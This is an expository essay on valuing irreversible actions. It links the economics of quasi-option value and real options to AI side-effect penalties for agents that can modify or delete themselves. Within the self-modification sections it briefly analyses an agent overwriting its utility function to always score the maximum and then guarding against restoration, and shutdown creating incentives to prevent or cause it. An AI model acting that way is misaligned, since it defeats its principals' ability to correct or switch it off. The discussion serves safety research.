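# Valuing irreversible actions when an agent can modify or dismantle itself

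## Irreversible actions and agents that can change themselves

An action is irreversible if restoring some earlier state afterward is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Examples include flooding a valley behind a dam and erasing the only copy of a file. Two fields have developed ways of counting the lost possibilities against such an action. Economists have formulas for the value of learning before committing, including quasi-option value, which is the gain from being able to use later information by postponing an irreversible step. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make artificial agents act as their designers intend, use side-effect penalties, which subtract from an agent's reward an amount that grows with how far the agent has changed its situation. Two such penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, specifically target actions that close off future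 possibilities. The difficulty in both fields is deciding how heavily to count the lost possibilities, and this becomes harder when an agent acts on its own code, goals or existence.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a set of test environments on small grids. In one, an agent has to walk past a box to reach a goal cell. The short route pushes the box down to a place where the agent cannot move it back. A longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back. The agent loses 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. These penalties are stipulated, and different values would produce different behaviour. If the penalty is smaller than the number of points lost by taking the longer route, an agent that maximises its score takes the short one anyway. If the penalty is very large, the agent gives up valuable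 things to keep the box movable, even if nobody will ever want to move it. The economic formulas are attractive here because they base the penalty on what somebody could later do with the option that would be lost.

In the box example, that "somebody" is easy to identify, because the agent that pushes the box and the agent that might later want to push it back run on the same code and have the same goal. This may not hold after self-modification, an action by which an agent changes the code, goals or beliefs that will govern its later actions. The option holder, meaning the person or system that will later decide whether to use a possibility, may then be a product of the action being evaluated. The measure of loss may also change, since an agent measures losses by its goal and may change that goal. An agent that deletes itself leaves no later agent to hold any option, but its principal (the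 person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and who may correct it or switch it off) may still have a great deal to lose.

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. In the box environment, it consists of the positions of the agent and the box. An action, a, is one of the moves open to the agent, in this case left, right, up or down. The next state may depend partly on chance, so the model includes a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′. The reward, r = R(s, a), is a number the agent receives after acting. Leike and colleagues give +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every time step, so a detour reduces the total reward. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, written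 a = π(s).

Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, and the sum of the discounted rewards is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1 there is no discounting. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected value is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability, E[X] = Σ p(x)·x. A ticket that pays 10 or nothing with equal odds has an expected value of 5. The value function V^π(s) = E[G | s, π] is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π.

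*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a somewhat richer model for agents that can change their own workings. The agent has a belief ρ, the probabilities it assigns to what it will observe next, which it uses to compute expected values. Its goal is a utility function u, which scores histories of actions and observations. Ordinary reward is the special case in which the score is the last number received from the environment. In principle, the agent might alter its policy, its goal or its beliefs.

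### Three senses of "irreversible"

Taken literally, "irreversible" covers too much. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows in one direction. If the description of a state includes the date, no action leads back to an earlier state, so the definition works only once someone has decided which features of the state matter. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic uses of the word in writing on sustainable development, and examines whether each use only describes or also evaluates. For an agent's decisions, it seems more useful to divide the cases by what prevents a return to the earlier state. A return may be impossible, it may take too many resources, or it may be feasible but never happen because nobody will choose it.

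In the notation, an action is impossible to undo if no policy can reach the earlier state from the state the action leads to. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, use a version for actions with several possible outcomes, in which an action is irreversible if no policy offers a route back from every outcome. In software, the usual cause of irreversibility is lost information, but keeping a copy does not always make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify the actions that AI agents take through software tools and set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state must exist, whoever is to undo the action must already have the authority to write that record back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.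 A message to the public permanently fails the last requirement, because deleting it does not make its readers forget it.

In most practical cases, the question is how much it costs to undo an action. Canonaco and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can always be undone in one step. Undoing an order can take more. If the parcel has already gone out, the agent has to return it, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, at a cost of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The cost is higher if the item becomes unavailable just as the agent tries to add it, because the agent then has to search again, and this can happen any number of times. Assuming that every possible outcome eventually occurs if the agent keeps trying, it will succeed, but no finite budget guarantees this. An order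 may therefore be "reversible" with a minimum cost of 12 and an unbounded worst-case cost, and somebody has to decide what cost is prohibitive and which of the two costs to compare with that limit.

Undoing a change can also destroy later work, a loss that is missed by counting only the steps needed to go back. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files, restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered the starting state exactly but erased what another person had written in the meantime. An agent that reinstalls last month's version of itself would likewise lose anything useful the newer version had stored in the overwritten parts, and it may lose more the longer it waits.

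In the remaining sense of the word, the way back is open and cheap, and the earlier state still never returns. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, measure something close to this. For each state and action their learning program keeps an estimate Φ(s, a) of the chance that the agent will be back in state s within K steps, and updates it according to whether the agent did come back. It then replaces the reward r with

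r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ(s, a)),

where λ sets the size of the charge. An action from which the agent always returns costs nothing extra, and one from which it never returns costs the full λ. But Φ records what the agent does, which is different from what it could do. An agent that walks through an unlocked door and has no reason to turn round will receive nearly the same charge as one that locks the door behind it and throws away the key. For a box or a door this looks like a defect of the measure. With changes to the agent itself the matter is less clear, because there the absence of any wish to return may be exactly the damage.

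Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose designer sets it to play chess and rewards it for winning. The agent discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it send a command in place of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Technically, this is about as reversible as an action can be, since one more command would restore the old function. But every situation now scores the maximum, so the agent has no motive to send that command, and the change is permanent if left to the agent. All it has left to care about is that no one else restores the old goal. The paper's model deliberately leaves out other people changing the agent back, but in practice reversal depends on them, and a designer with access to the code could do it easily.

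Calling an action irreversible therefore requires saying for whom. This causes trouble even with everyday tools. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of the registry's tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 agreed with the draft labels and 67 put the action in a class that is harder to undo. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change. Because an author did the rating with AI help, the figures are weak evidence about which labels are right, but they show how much a rating can depend on assumptions that the label leaves unstated.

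### Four things an agent can do to itself

An agent can change its code without changing its goal, for example by installing a faster search procedure, rewriting its instructions or adding a tool. Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by treating each action as both an ordinary move in the world and a choice of the policy that will pick the next action. An agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current policy again. Self-modification can also be accidental, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in their framework, because an agent that adjusts its behaviour to experience by a fixed rule is still following that rule.

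Agents already change their own code routinely. In Xu's *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a language model with fixed weights first solves tasks and then rewrites the program that runs it, including the system prompt, the tools and the control of execution. In one run, this program grew from 49 lines to 430. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats such work as its own research area, in which the limiting case is changing the agent's entire source code. Overwriting a setting in such a program destroys the old value unless it was saved. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests remedies for this problem.

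Changing an agent's goal is different from changing its code, although an observer might not be able to tell which was changed. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. A change of goal could therefore produce any new behaviour that a change of code produces. The two differ in whether the agent has a reason to reverse a mistake. An agent that keeps its old goal has a reason to change back if its new code serves that goal badly, provided the new code is good enough for it to notice. If the goal itself has changed, the agent judges by the new goal and may find nothing to correct.

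Everitt and colleagues hold the agent's beliefs fixed, an assumption they describe as mainly technical. But an agent could erase a memory, edit its model of the world, or set the probability of an unwelcome possibility to zero. Such an edit changes the agent's probabilities directly, rather than through evidence as learning does, and the effect can be hard for the agent to repair. Under the usual rule for updating on evidence, a possibility with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The edit can also do damage that the agent's own calculations will not reveal, because the agent now computes expected values from the edited probabilities.

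Finally, an agent can shut down or delete itself. Someone else can restart it after a shutdown if its code and memory are still intact in storage, but nobody can once every copy has been deleted. The agent cannot reverse either step itself, so any remaining option belongs to other people. The formalism has no natural value for what follows, and the modeller must choose one. Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown means a return of zero, an agent that expects any other return from carrying on can gain either by preventing its shutdown or by bringing it about.

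### The planning module

One example is simple enough to carry the arithmetic for both the economic formulas and the penalties. An agent has a planning module, the part of its code that turns a goal into a sequence of steps, and it may replace this module with a new one. There are two periods. Compared with the old module, the new one is worth either +3 or −2 in each period, with equal odds:

x = +3 with probability ½, x = −2 with probability ½.

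Chance determines x once, so the new module has the same value in both periods. Running the old module is worth 0 in either period, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The agent's goal stays the same throughout, and the new module is worth +3 or −2 according to that goal.

When the agent installs the new module, it may delete the old copy or keep it. Storage and switching back are both free, so deletion affects only whether the agent can return to the old module before the second period. If it deletes the copy, the new module runs in both periods, whatever x turns out to be. The agent may also run the old module for the first period and decide before the second whether to install the new one.

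This set-up doesn't specify what anyone knows about x when the second period begins or who decides at that point, and the answers depend on both. The agent may have learned x by running the new module, somebody else may have tested it in the meantime, or x may still be unknown. If the new module has been running, it decides whether to bring back the old one, and a module that plans badly may also misjudge how well it plans. The copy of the old module could then stay in storage and never be used, even though restoring it would be free.

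## Quasi-option value: what it is worth to learn before an irreversible choice

The economic formulas grew out of arguments about wild land. In 1967 the economist John Krutilla called for public protection of places of natural beauty, arguing that markets give nobody an incentive to provide them. His plea directly inspired a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, according to Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*. Arrow and Fisher showed that such places have a value beyond the enjoyment they will provide, if destroying them is irreversible and people will later learn more about what they are worth. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion from a planned ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity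 with its expected value will make irreversible decisions too often.

Dasgupta restates Arrow and Fisher's argument with a forest that a planner may clear for mining. The planner decides today, and decides again one period later, after learning whether cleared land is a benefit or a burden. Clearing a unit of land brings a net benefit B₀ today. In the next period a cleared unit brings a loss L with probability q and a gain otherwise, and the gain is large enough to make the expected benefit positive. If the planner could restore the forest for free, today's decision would depend only on whether B₀ is positive. If clearing is permanent, the planner should clear today only if

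B₀ > qL/(1 + r),

where r is the discount rate. The right-hand side is the expected loss from being stuck with cleared land after bad news. The possible gain does not appear, because a planner who waits can still clear the land after good news and collect the gain then.

Economists took longer to settle what kind of quantity quasi-option value is. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, points out that Arrow and Fisher described it as a reduction in the net benefits of development, while Krutilla and Fisher later described it as a correction that leads a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished it from the value of information in the overall decision and showed that one bounds the other. Hanemann also found that some of the results need modifying when the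 planner can develop any fraction of the land, instead of all or none.

### Three decision-makers

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares three decision-makers who face the same all-or-nothing choice but have different expectations about the future. Let d₁ = 1 if the decision-maker takes the irreversible action in the first of two periods, and d₁ = 0 otherwise. Likewise, let d₂ = 1 if the decision-maker has taken it by the second period. Because the action is irreversible, d₁ = 1 implies d₂ = 1. The payoffs are u₁(d₁) in the first period and u₂(d₁, d₂, θ) in the second, where θ is whatever the decision-maker does not know at the start, such as the medicinal value of a plant or the quality of new software.

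One decision-maker anticipates learning θ before the second period. For this person, holding off in the first period is worth

V^l(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}].

Another knows that it is possible to postpone the action but expects no news, so that holding off is worth

V^p(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

The two formulas differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. Someone who learns θ can choose the better option for each value of θ, while someone who expects no news has to choose one option for all values.

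The last decision-maker sees the choice as now or never, and values holding off at

V^n(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

All three put the same value on acting at once, V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], because acting leaves nothing to decide later. The differences between them give quasi-option value (QOV) and simple option value (SOV):

QOV = V^l(0) − V^p(0)

SOV = V^p(0) − V^n(0)

QOV is the gain from new information if the decision-maker postpones the action, and SOV is the value of being able to act later when no new information arrives. A conventional cost–benefit analysis leaves out both and recommends the action whenever its net present value, NPV = V(1) − V^n(0), is positive.

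### The decision rule

A decision-maker who will learn θ should act now only if V(1) > V^l(0). Subtracting V^n(0) from both sides turns the left side into NPV. The right side becomes V^l(0) − V^n(0), and adding and subtracting V^p(0) splits it in two:

V^l(0) − V^n(0) = [V^l(0) − V^p(0)] + [V^p(0) − V^n(0)] = QOV + SOV.

Acting now is therefore strictly better if, and only if,

NPV > QOV + SOV.

If the inequality is reversed, waiting is better, and if the two sides are equal, the timing makes no difference. An NPV greater than QOV alone is not enough to justify acting now. Someone who waits does not forgo the whole NPV, because the action may still be worth taking in the second period, and SOV accounts for this.

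The rule allows for irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which are then weighed against its costs. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote this passage against the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had disputed that quasi-option value (QOV) is always positive. They trace the disagreement to a confusion between QOV and the net benefit of preservation, V^l(0) − V(1), which can be negative.

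### The planning module with the old copy deleted

In the planning-module example, the new module is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2 per period, an average of 0.5, and the old one is worth 0. Suppose that installing the new module means deleting the old copy, and that someone else tests the new module during the first period, so its quality is known before the second period whether or not the agent has installed it.

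| Course of action | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | 0.5 | 0.5 | V(1) = 1 |
| Wait, then decide with the test result | 0 | ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 | V^l(0) = 1.5 |
| Wait, then decide without it | 0 | 0.5 | V^p(0) = 0.5 |
| Never install | 0 | 0 | V^n(0) = 0 |

The table gives NPV = 1 − 0 = 1, QOV = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and SOV = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The two option values add up to 1.5, which is more than the NPV of 1, so the agent should wait. An agent that considered only installing the module now or never would install it now, because 1 is more than 0. An agent that knew it could wait but expected no test result would also install it now, because 1 is more than 0.5, so the prospect of the result reverses the decision.

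The condition for the forest gives the same answer. By waiting, the agent gives up 0.5, the expected benefit of using the new module in the first period. In return, it has a probability of ½ of avoiding a loss of 2 in the second period, an expected gain of 1.

The decision depends on the odds. If the chance of +3 is c, installing now is worth 2(5c − 2) and waiting is worth 3c. An agent that treats the choice as now or never installs the module whenever c is above 40%. One that accounts for the coming test installs it immediately only if c is above 4/7, or about 57%. A larger gain can also justify acting at once. If the good outcome is +5 instead of +3, at even odds, installing now is worth 3 and waiting is worth 2.5. QOV is still 1, because the loss the test would help avoid has not changed.

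The test's reliability matters as much. Suppose the test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, for good and bad modules alike. After a good verdict, the module's expected value per period is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, and after a bad one it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. An agent that waits will install the module only after a good verdict, which comes half the time, so waiting is worth 1, the same as installing now. QOV has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and with a less reliable test the agent should not wait. At 60% reliability, the test result is worth nothing, because even after a bad verdict the module's expected value is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so the agent loses nothing by installing it anyway.

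### Why quasi-option value is never negative

In this model, free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, because it is always possible to ignore it. Whatever an uninformed person would do in the second period, an informed one can do too, and will depart from it only if θ shows that something else is better. The informed person therefore does at least as well for every value of θ, and so at least as well on average:

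E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}] ≥ max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive this from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions, which applies because the maximum is a convex function. The reason SOV cannot be negative is simpler: nobody has to use the option to act later.

QOV is zero when no possible news would change the second-period decision. If the new module were worth either +3 or +1, the agent would install it after any test result, so QOV would be 0 even though the deletion would be just as permanent. A penalty equal to QOV would depend on how likely somebody is to regret the action and how much they would lose, unlike the fixed penalties in the box environment of Leike and colleagues.

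For the planning module, QOV is the smaller of the expected loss the agent avoids by finding out that the module is bad (½ × 2 = 1) and the expected gain it secures by finding out that the module is good (½ × 3 = 1.5), so it is 1. An agent that would install the module without further information benefits only if it learns that the module is bad, and one that would leave it alone benefits only if it learns that the module is good. QOV is therefore highest, at 1.2, when c = 40% and the uninformed agent would be indifferent in the second period. It falls towards zero as the agent becomes certain either way.

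QOV does not require risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. The agent in the example cares only about expected value, and it should wait because waiting raises that value from 1 to 1.5. Economists also use "option value" for an older concept, the difference between the most a person would pay in advance to keep something available and the expected benefit of having it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost–benefit analysis, explains that this difference arises for risk-averse people and can be positive or negative. A modeller can include risk aversion in QOV by measuring payoffs in utility instead of money, as Fisher and Hanemann note, and the argument stays the same.

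### How large it is in practice

In a 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann present a partly hypothetical calculation for a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, the plant is perennial, and breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any benefit and a 90% chance that developing it does. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, yet the option value is still $0.328 billion. Developing the land immediately is justified only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored what research might reveal would develop it for any excess.

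The calculation shows that a modest chance of good news can matter even when the averages strongly favour development. It is weaker evidence about typical magnitudes, because the probabilities and maximum benefits are assumed. Studies that estimate quasi-option value are too few and too different to provide a standard figure. The OECD chapter describes one of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value did justify more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation that respondents implicitly required for deciding now, instead of a year later with more information, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

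### The value of information

Since QOV measures a gain from information, it is tempting to equate it with what decision theorists call the value of information. The difference lies in the first-period choice. QOV assumes that the decision-maker waits in the first period, with or without news coming. The value of information lets the decision-maker do whatever is best in each case:

value of information = max{V(1), V^l(0)} − max{V(1), V^p(0)}.

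For the planning module this is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, half of QOV. Without a test, the agent would have installed the module immediately and expected to gain 1, so the test raises its expected gain only from 1 to 1.5.

Fisher and Hanemann compare the value of information with QOV in each possible case. If waiting is best both with and without news, the two are equal. If the prospect of news changes the best first-period choice from acting to waiting, as in the module example, QOV is larger. If acting now is best either way, the news has no value, but QOV can still be positive. For example, if the good outcome is +5, the agent installs the module immediately whether or not a test is coming, and QOV is still 1. The value of information is therefore a lower bound on QOV when the choice is all-or-nothing. This bound holds only for news that arrives between the first-period and second-period choices.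 If the agent in the original example could have the test result before the first period, it would install only a good module and earn 6 half the time, or 3 on average, so the result would be worth 2, which is more than the QOV of 1.

Not everyone uses "quasi-option value" for the same quantity. The OECD chapter prefers to define it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, either acting now or never acting. For the module this is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, whereas Traeger's QOV is 1. Someone who confused the two and added SOV to 0.5 would get 1, the same as NPV, and would wrongly conclude that the timing made no difference.

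### Quasi-option value as a charge on the action

Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper presents QOV as a "shadow tax" on development. A planner who ignores coming news compares V^p(0) with V(1). Subtracting QOV from V(1) corrects the comparison, because

V^p(0) − [V(1) − QOV] = V^l(0) − V(1).

In the module example, an agent that expects no news values waiting at 0.5 and installing at 1, so it installs. A penalty of 1 on installing lowers that value to 0, so the agent waits, and the difference of 0.5 is exactly the true advantage of waiting. The penalty has the same form as a side-effect penalty, and its size follows from the economic model.

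The right charge depends on what the agent already takes into account. An agent that considers only installing now or never needs a charge of QOV + SOV, or 1.5. An agent that knows it can postpone the installation but ignores the test needs a charge of 1. An agent that plans for the test needs no charge, and imposing one can lead it to the wrong decision. For example, if the good outcome is +5, such an agent correctly prefers installing now, worth 3, to waiting, worth 2.5. A charge of 1 would reduce the value of installing now to 2, and the agent would wrongly wait.

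Fisher and Hanemann accept Freeman's point that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it. This limits its use as a penalty. To compute it, a designer needs the possible outcomes, their probabilities and a forecast of what people will learn, and anyone who has these can work out directly whether the agent should act. The penalty is most useful when the designer expects people to learn something that the agent's planning doesn't account for.

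Some irreversible actions come in degrees, as when an agent can replace any fraction of its code. Graham-Tomasi shows that, when each additional unit of developed land adds less benefit than the one before, a planner who expects news still develops no more land in the first period than one who does not, and usually less. But the correct tax per unit is then the expected second-period loss from the last unit developed, counted only over the outcomes in which the planner would want to take that unit back. This differs from QOV, which is a difference between totals. A penalty for partial changes would have to be based on this marginal loss, which the all-or-nothing formula does not provide.

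### What the result assumes

The decision rule and the claim that QOV is never negative rest on four assumptions.

1. There is a single chooser with fixed preferences. V^l(0) is the right value for waiting only if whoever decides in the second period picks the option with the higher u₂, as the first-period chooser measures it.

2. Information arrives whatever the chooser does. Fisher and Hanemann defend this for wild land because scientists can discover a plant's worth by research, without anyone developing its habitat. They agree that their conclusions do not carry over to cases in which only the action itself produces the information.

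3. The chooser's prior, meaning the probabilities held before any news arrives, is correct. Suppose the agent believes that the chance of a good module is 60% when it is really 50%. It will value installing now at 2 and waiting at 1.8, and by installing it will give up 0.5 at the true odds. An agent that is certain the module is good will calculate a QOV of zero.

4. Waiting has no cost beyond delay. A chooser who waits misses the first-period benefit and may discount later benefits, but the option stays open on the same terms and nothing else gets worse in the meantime. Climate policy violates this assumption, as the OECD chapter observes: if governments postpone costly measures in order to learn more, warming continues, and the warming is irreversible too.

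## Real options: what it is worth to choose the date of an irreversible act

Quasi-option value applies to a choice between acting at one date and waiting until another. Often, though, the decision-maker can keep waiting as new information arrives, and must choose the best time to act. Economists took the mathematics for this problem from finance. A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that a firm with the chance to build a factory holds something very similar, because it can pay the construction cost, now or later, and receive an asset whose value fluctuates. This is a real option, the right to take a costly and irreversible action at a time of one's choosing. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value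 as part of the cost of building.

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building it now brings a net gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The full cost of building now is $800 plus the $386 option the firm gives up, or $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642 or, at a cost of $800, if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

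Pindyck also derives the $386 using the method traders use to price options. In this version, the firm holds the option and sells 8.5 borrowed widgets, which it must buy back next year. If the price rises, the option is worth $850 and the widgets cost $1,275 to replace. If it falls, the option is worth nothing and the widgets cost $425. The firm is $425 down in both cases, so the combination carries no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate. That rate and the fee for borrowing the widgets determine the option's value today. The method needs no assumption about investors' attitudes to risk, but it does need a market in widgets or in something whose price moves exactly with theirs.

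### When the value never stops changing

In the widget example, all uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, removed this restriction. One of their cases is a canal through Everglades National Park, which a government can postpone at any time but whose ecological damage it cannot undo. Let V, without brackets or superscripts, be the value of the finished project, meaning the present value of everything it will yield. McDonald and Siegel assume that V follows a geometric Brownian motion:

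dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Over a short time dt, V grows by an expected fraction α dt and also receives a random shock. Here dz is a normally distributed random number with mean zero and variance dt, and the volatility σ sets the size of the shocks. Both the growth and the shock are proportional to V, so the shocks are percentage changes and V never falls below zero. The decision-maker knows the project's current value but not its future value.

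The project has a fixed, unrecoverable cost I, and the opportunity to invest never expires. The decision therefore doesn't depend on the date, and the best rule is to act as soon as V reaches a fixed threshold V*. Finding V* also requires the riskless interest rate r and the payout rate δ = μ − α, where μ is the total return that investors require from an asset as risky as the project. If the project's value grows at less than μ, its owner must receive the rest as income, like the dividend on a share, and someone who is still waiting misses that income. If δ were zero, waiting would cost nothing, so nobody would ever act.

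Let F(V) be the value of the option. Pindyck's derivation repeats the widget argument over very short intervals. An investor holds the option and sells short F′(V) units of the project, or of an asset that moves with it, so that the random shocks cancel. What remains is a gain of ½σ²V²F″ dt, which comes from the curvature of F, minus a payment of δVF′ dt to whoever lent the asset. Because the combination is riskless, it must earn r on its value, F − VF′. Rearranging gives

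½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.

Three conditions single out the solution. The option is worthless if the project is, so F(0) = 0. At the threshold, the option is worth exactly what acting yields, so F(V*) = V* − I. The two curves must also have the same slope there, F′(V*) = 1, because otherwise a slightly different threshold would do better. A function of the form F(V) = aVᵇ satisfies the equation if ½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0. The positive solution is

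b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²},

and the other two conditions then give

V* = [b/(b − 1)]·I and a = (V* − I)/(V*)ᵇ.

With a positive payout rate, b is greater than 1, so the threshold is above the cost whenever there is any volatility. Following the ordinary rule of acting when benefits exceed costs then means acting too early.

### Waiting for twice the cost

Suppose that r and δ are both 4% a year and σ is 20%. The terms in r − δ vanish and 2r/σ² = 0.08/0.04 = 2, so b = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2 and V* = 2I. The decision-maker should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If it is worth 1.5 times its cost, acting now yields 0.5I, but the option is worth 0.25 × 1.5² × I = 0.5625I, so waiting is slightly better.

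This case follows McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb for decision-makers who care only about expected value. If V has no expected growth and its variance σ² equals the interest rate, the threshold is exactly twice the cost. The published version, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), assumes risk-averse, well-diversified investors when valuing the option, and again finds that waiting until V is twice the cost can be best at reasonable parameter values.

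The answer is sensitive to volatility. With both rates still at 4%, the formulas give:

| Volatility σ | b | Threshold V*/I | Value of the option when V = I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 0.13 I |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 I |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | 0.36 I |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 0.45 I |

Higher volatility makes large rises and large falls more likely. The holder profits from the rises and can ignore the falls by not acting, so the option gains value and using it up loses more. Pindyck sees this in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen but seemed less predictable than before, and oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. But McDonald and Siegel note that higher volatility can also raise the return that risk-averse investors demand, which can reduce the option's value.

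A higher payout rate δ lowers the threshold, because waiting forgoes more income. With volatility at 20%, raising δ from 4% to 8% lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.39 times the cost. A chance that the opportunity will suddenly become worthless also lowers it.

When an agent replaces part of its own code, the main cost may be the loss of the old part, whose value can also change. McDonald and Siegel cover this case by letting the cost follow its own random path. The decision-maker should then act when the ratio of V to the cost reaches a threshold, and σ² becomes the variance of V plus the variance of the cost, minus twice their covariance. Suppose that the values of the new and old modules each have 20% volatility and no expected growth, and that the discount rate is 4%. If the two values move independently, the new module must be worth 2.62 times the old one before the agent should make the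 replacement. With a correlation of one half, the required ratio is 2. If they always move together, it is 1, because the ratio between them never changes and the agent gains nothing by waiting.

### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their measure, the Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV), is the value of choosing now or later with learning, minus the value of choosing now or never. In the two-period notation of Traeger, this is

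DPOV = max{V(1), V^l(0)} − max{V(1), V^n(0)}.

Like quasi-option value (QOV), it is never negative. But QOV assumes that the decision-maker waits, whereas DPOV lets the decision-maker do whatever is best. Traeger relates it to QOV, simple option value (SOV) and net present value (NPV) as follows:

DPOV = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [V^l(0) − V(1)]₋,

where [x]₊ is the larger of x and 0, and [x]₋ is the smaller of x and 0. If waiting is best, the last term is zero, and DPOV is QOV + SOV minus any positive NPV. If acting now is best, the last term cancels everything else and DPOV is zero. In the planning-module example, where an agent may install a new module and delete the old one, QOV is 1, SOV is 0.5 and NPV is 1, so DPOV is 0.5. If the good outcome is +5 instead of +3, the agent should install the module at once. DPOV is then 0, while QOV is still 1.

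Traeger compares the measures in two examples. In both, a project costs 1 and has even odds of a high payoff or none. The high payoff is 2 in one example and 4 in the other. Postponing the project for one period multiplies both cost and payoff by the discount factor γ, and the decision-maker learns the payoff in the meantime.

| | Payoff 2 or 0 | Payoff 4 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| NPV | 0 | 1 |
| SOV | 0 | γ |
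| QOV | γ/2 | γ/2 |
| DPOV | γ/2 | the larger of 3γ/2 − 1 and 0 |

With the smaller payoff, the project is worth nothing on average, now or later. All the value of waiting comes from learning, so the two option values are equal. With the larger payoff, QOV stays the same, because the decision-maker can still use the news to avoid spending 1 on a failure half the time. But waiting now delays a project that is worth 1 on average, so it is better than acting at once only if 3γ/2 is more than 1, that is, if γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, DPOV is 0.35. At γ = 0.6, DPOV is zero and the decision-maker should act at once, although QOV is still 0.3.

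### The dispute over equivalence

Environmental economists disagreed over the resemblance between the two values. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a working paper later published in a journal in 2000, Fisher (1997) tried to show that they are formally equivalent. A proof would have given environmental economists what Fisher called a "license" to use results from the much larger literature on investment and financial options.

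Fisher's argument changes the comparison in DPOV. In Dixit and Pindyck's version, someone who does not act now never acts, and receives V^n(0). Fisher put V^p(0) in its place, which allows this person to act later without news. Fisher then subtracted one maximum from the other as if V(1) cancelled out:

max{V(1), V^l(0)} − max{V(1), V^p(0)} = V^l(0) − V^p(0).

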